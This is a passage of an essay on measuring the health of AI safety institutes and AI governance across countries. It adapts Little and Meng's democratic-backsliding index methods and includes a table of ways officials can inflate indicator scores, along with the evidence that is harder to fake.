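Some of this applies to AI governance. Little and Meng treat a fact as objective if several qualified experts with the same information would reach the same answer. Experts would agree on how many developers have testing agreements, but not on how much a missing director matters. In the American profile since June, the −2 for published results is closer to a count, while the +1 for testing access is a judgment about work that few people can see.

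In February 2025, many commentators on the American institute relied on the same few news reports, so their judgments could also share a bias. If ten of them agreed that the institute was finished, their agreement was much weaker evidence than ten independent observations.

Little and Meng's main index weights all countries equally. When they weighted countries by population instead, the index fell noticeably from about 2018, but this result was highly sensitive to the scores of the largest countries. Anyone building a global index of AI safety policy would also have to choose how to weight countries. If they weighted each country by the number of frontier developers it hosts, the American score would largely determine the result.

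Little and Meng's best argument against hidden erosion does not apply to AI governance. They argue that manipulation that keeps leaders in power should eventually show up in election results. AI governance has no such regular outcome, because serious incidents are rare and poorly recorded. A testing body could decline for years before anything happened that its tests would have caught. Steady visible indicators are therefore less reassuring for AI than for democracy, and Gorokhovskaia's objection is stronger.

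Little and Meng studied trends across about 200 countries and warned that their index should not be used to score any single country. Totals for only three jurisdictions deserve at least as much caution. Much of the evidence about AI policy consists of separate events, such as a resignation or a deleted web page. Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to measuring backsliding, notes that event data show how erosion happens in practice but are hard to combine to compare countries. The written reasons in each cell keep some of the detail that a number loses.

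### How officials can game the indicators

Once officials know which figures observers follow, they can improve the figures without improving the work. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Officials can raise their score on each of the seven indicators with little effort.

| Indicator | Cheap way to raise the score | Better evidence |
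|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Add broad tasks without staff to do them | Finished work on each task |
| Money | Announce a total for several years, or the same sum twice | Spending in later accounts |
| Staff | Count administrators as part of a testing body | Number of testers and their length of service |
| Testing access | Sign more agreements with weaker terms | Models tested, days of access, safeguards removed |
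| Published results | Split one report into several, or cover only rivals' models | Findings that developers or other laboratories confirm |
| Binding duties | Pass duties that start late or cover almost nobody | Number of developers bound today |
| Enforcement | Send many questionnaires | Orders, fines, and changes in what companies do |

The center could easily meet NIST's target of eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with eight short reports on Chinese models and publish nothing about American ones. An observer can guard against that by recording the subject of each report and whether the center tested the model before release.

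The hardest evidence to fake is a serious flaw that a testing body finds and the developer then acknowledges, because a company has little to gain by inventing one in its own product. Audited spending is also hard to fake, though it does not show whether the money bought useful work. A regulator's penalty against an unwilling company is similarly strong evidence, because the company has strong reason to contest a weak case in court.

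All of this evidence is much easier to hide than to invent, so an acknowledged flaw should raise a score substantially, while the lack of an acknowledged flaw should lower it only slightly.

Observers may also push officials toward less visible cuts. If repealing a law brings bad headlines, a government may instead delay the law or leave its regulator short of staff. Little and Meng modeled this problem with a leader who chooses between blatant and subtle violations. A higher penalty for getting caught can make the leader switch to subtle violations, but it should also reduce violations overall because breaking the rules becomes less attractive. A government that quietly neglects an AI law instead of repealing it still does harm, but its successor can resume enforcement without a new vote.
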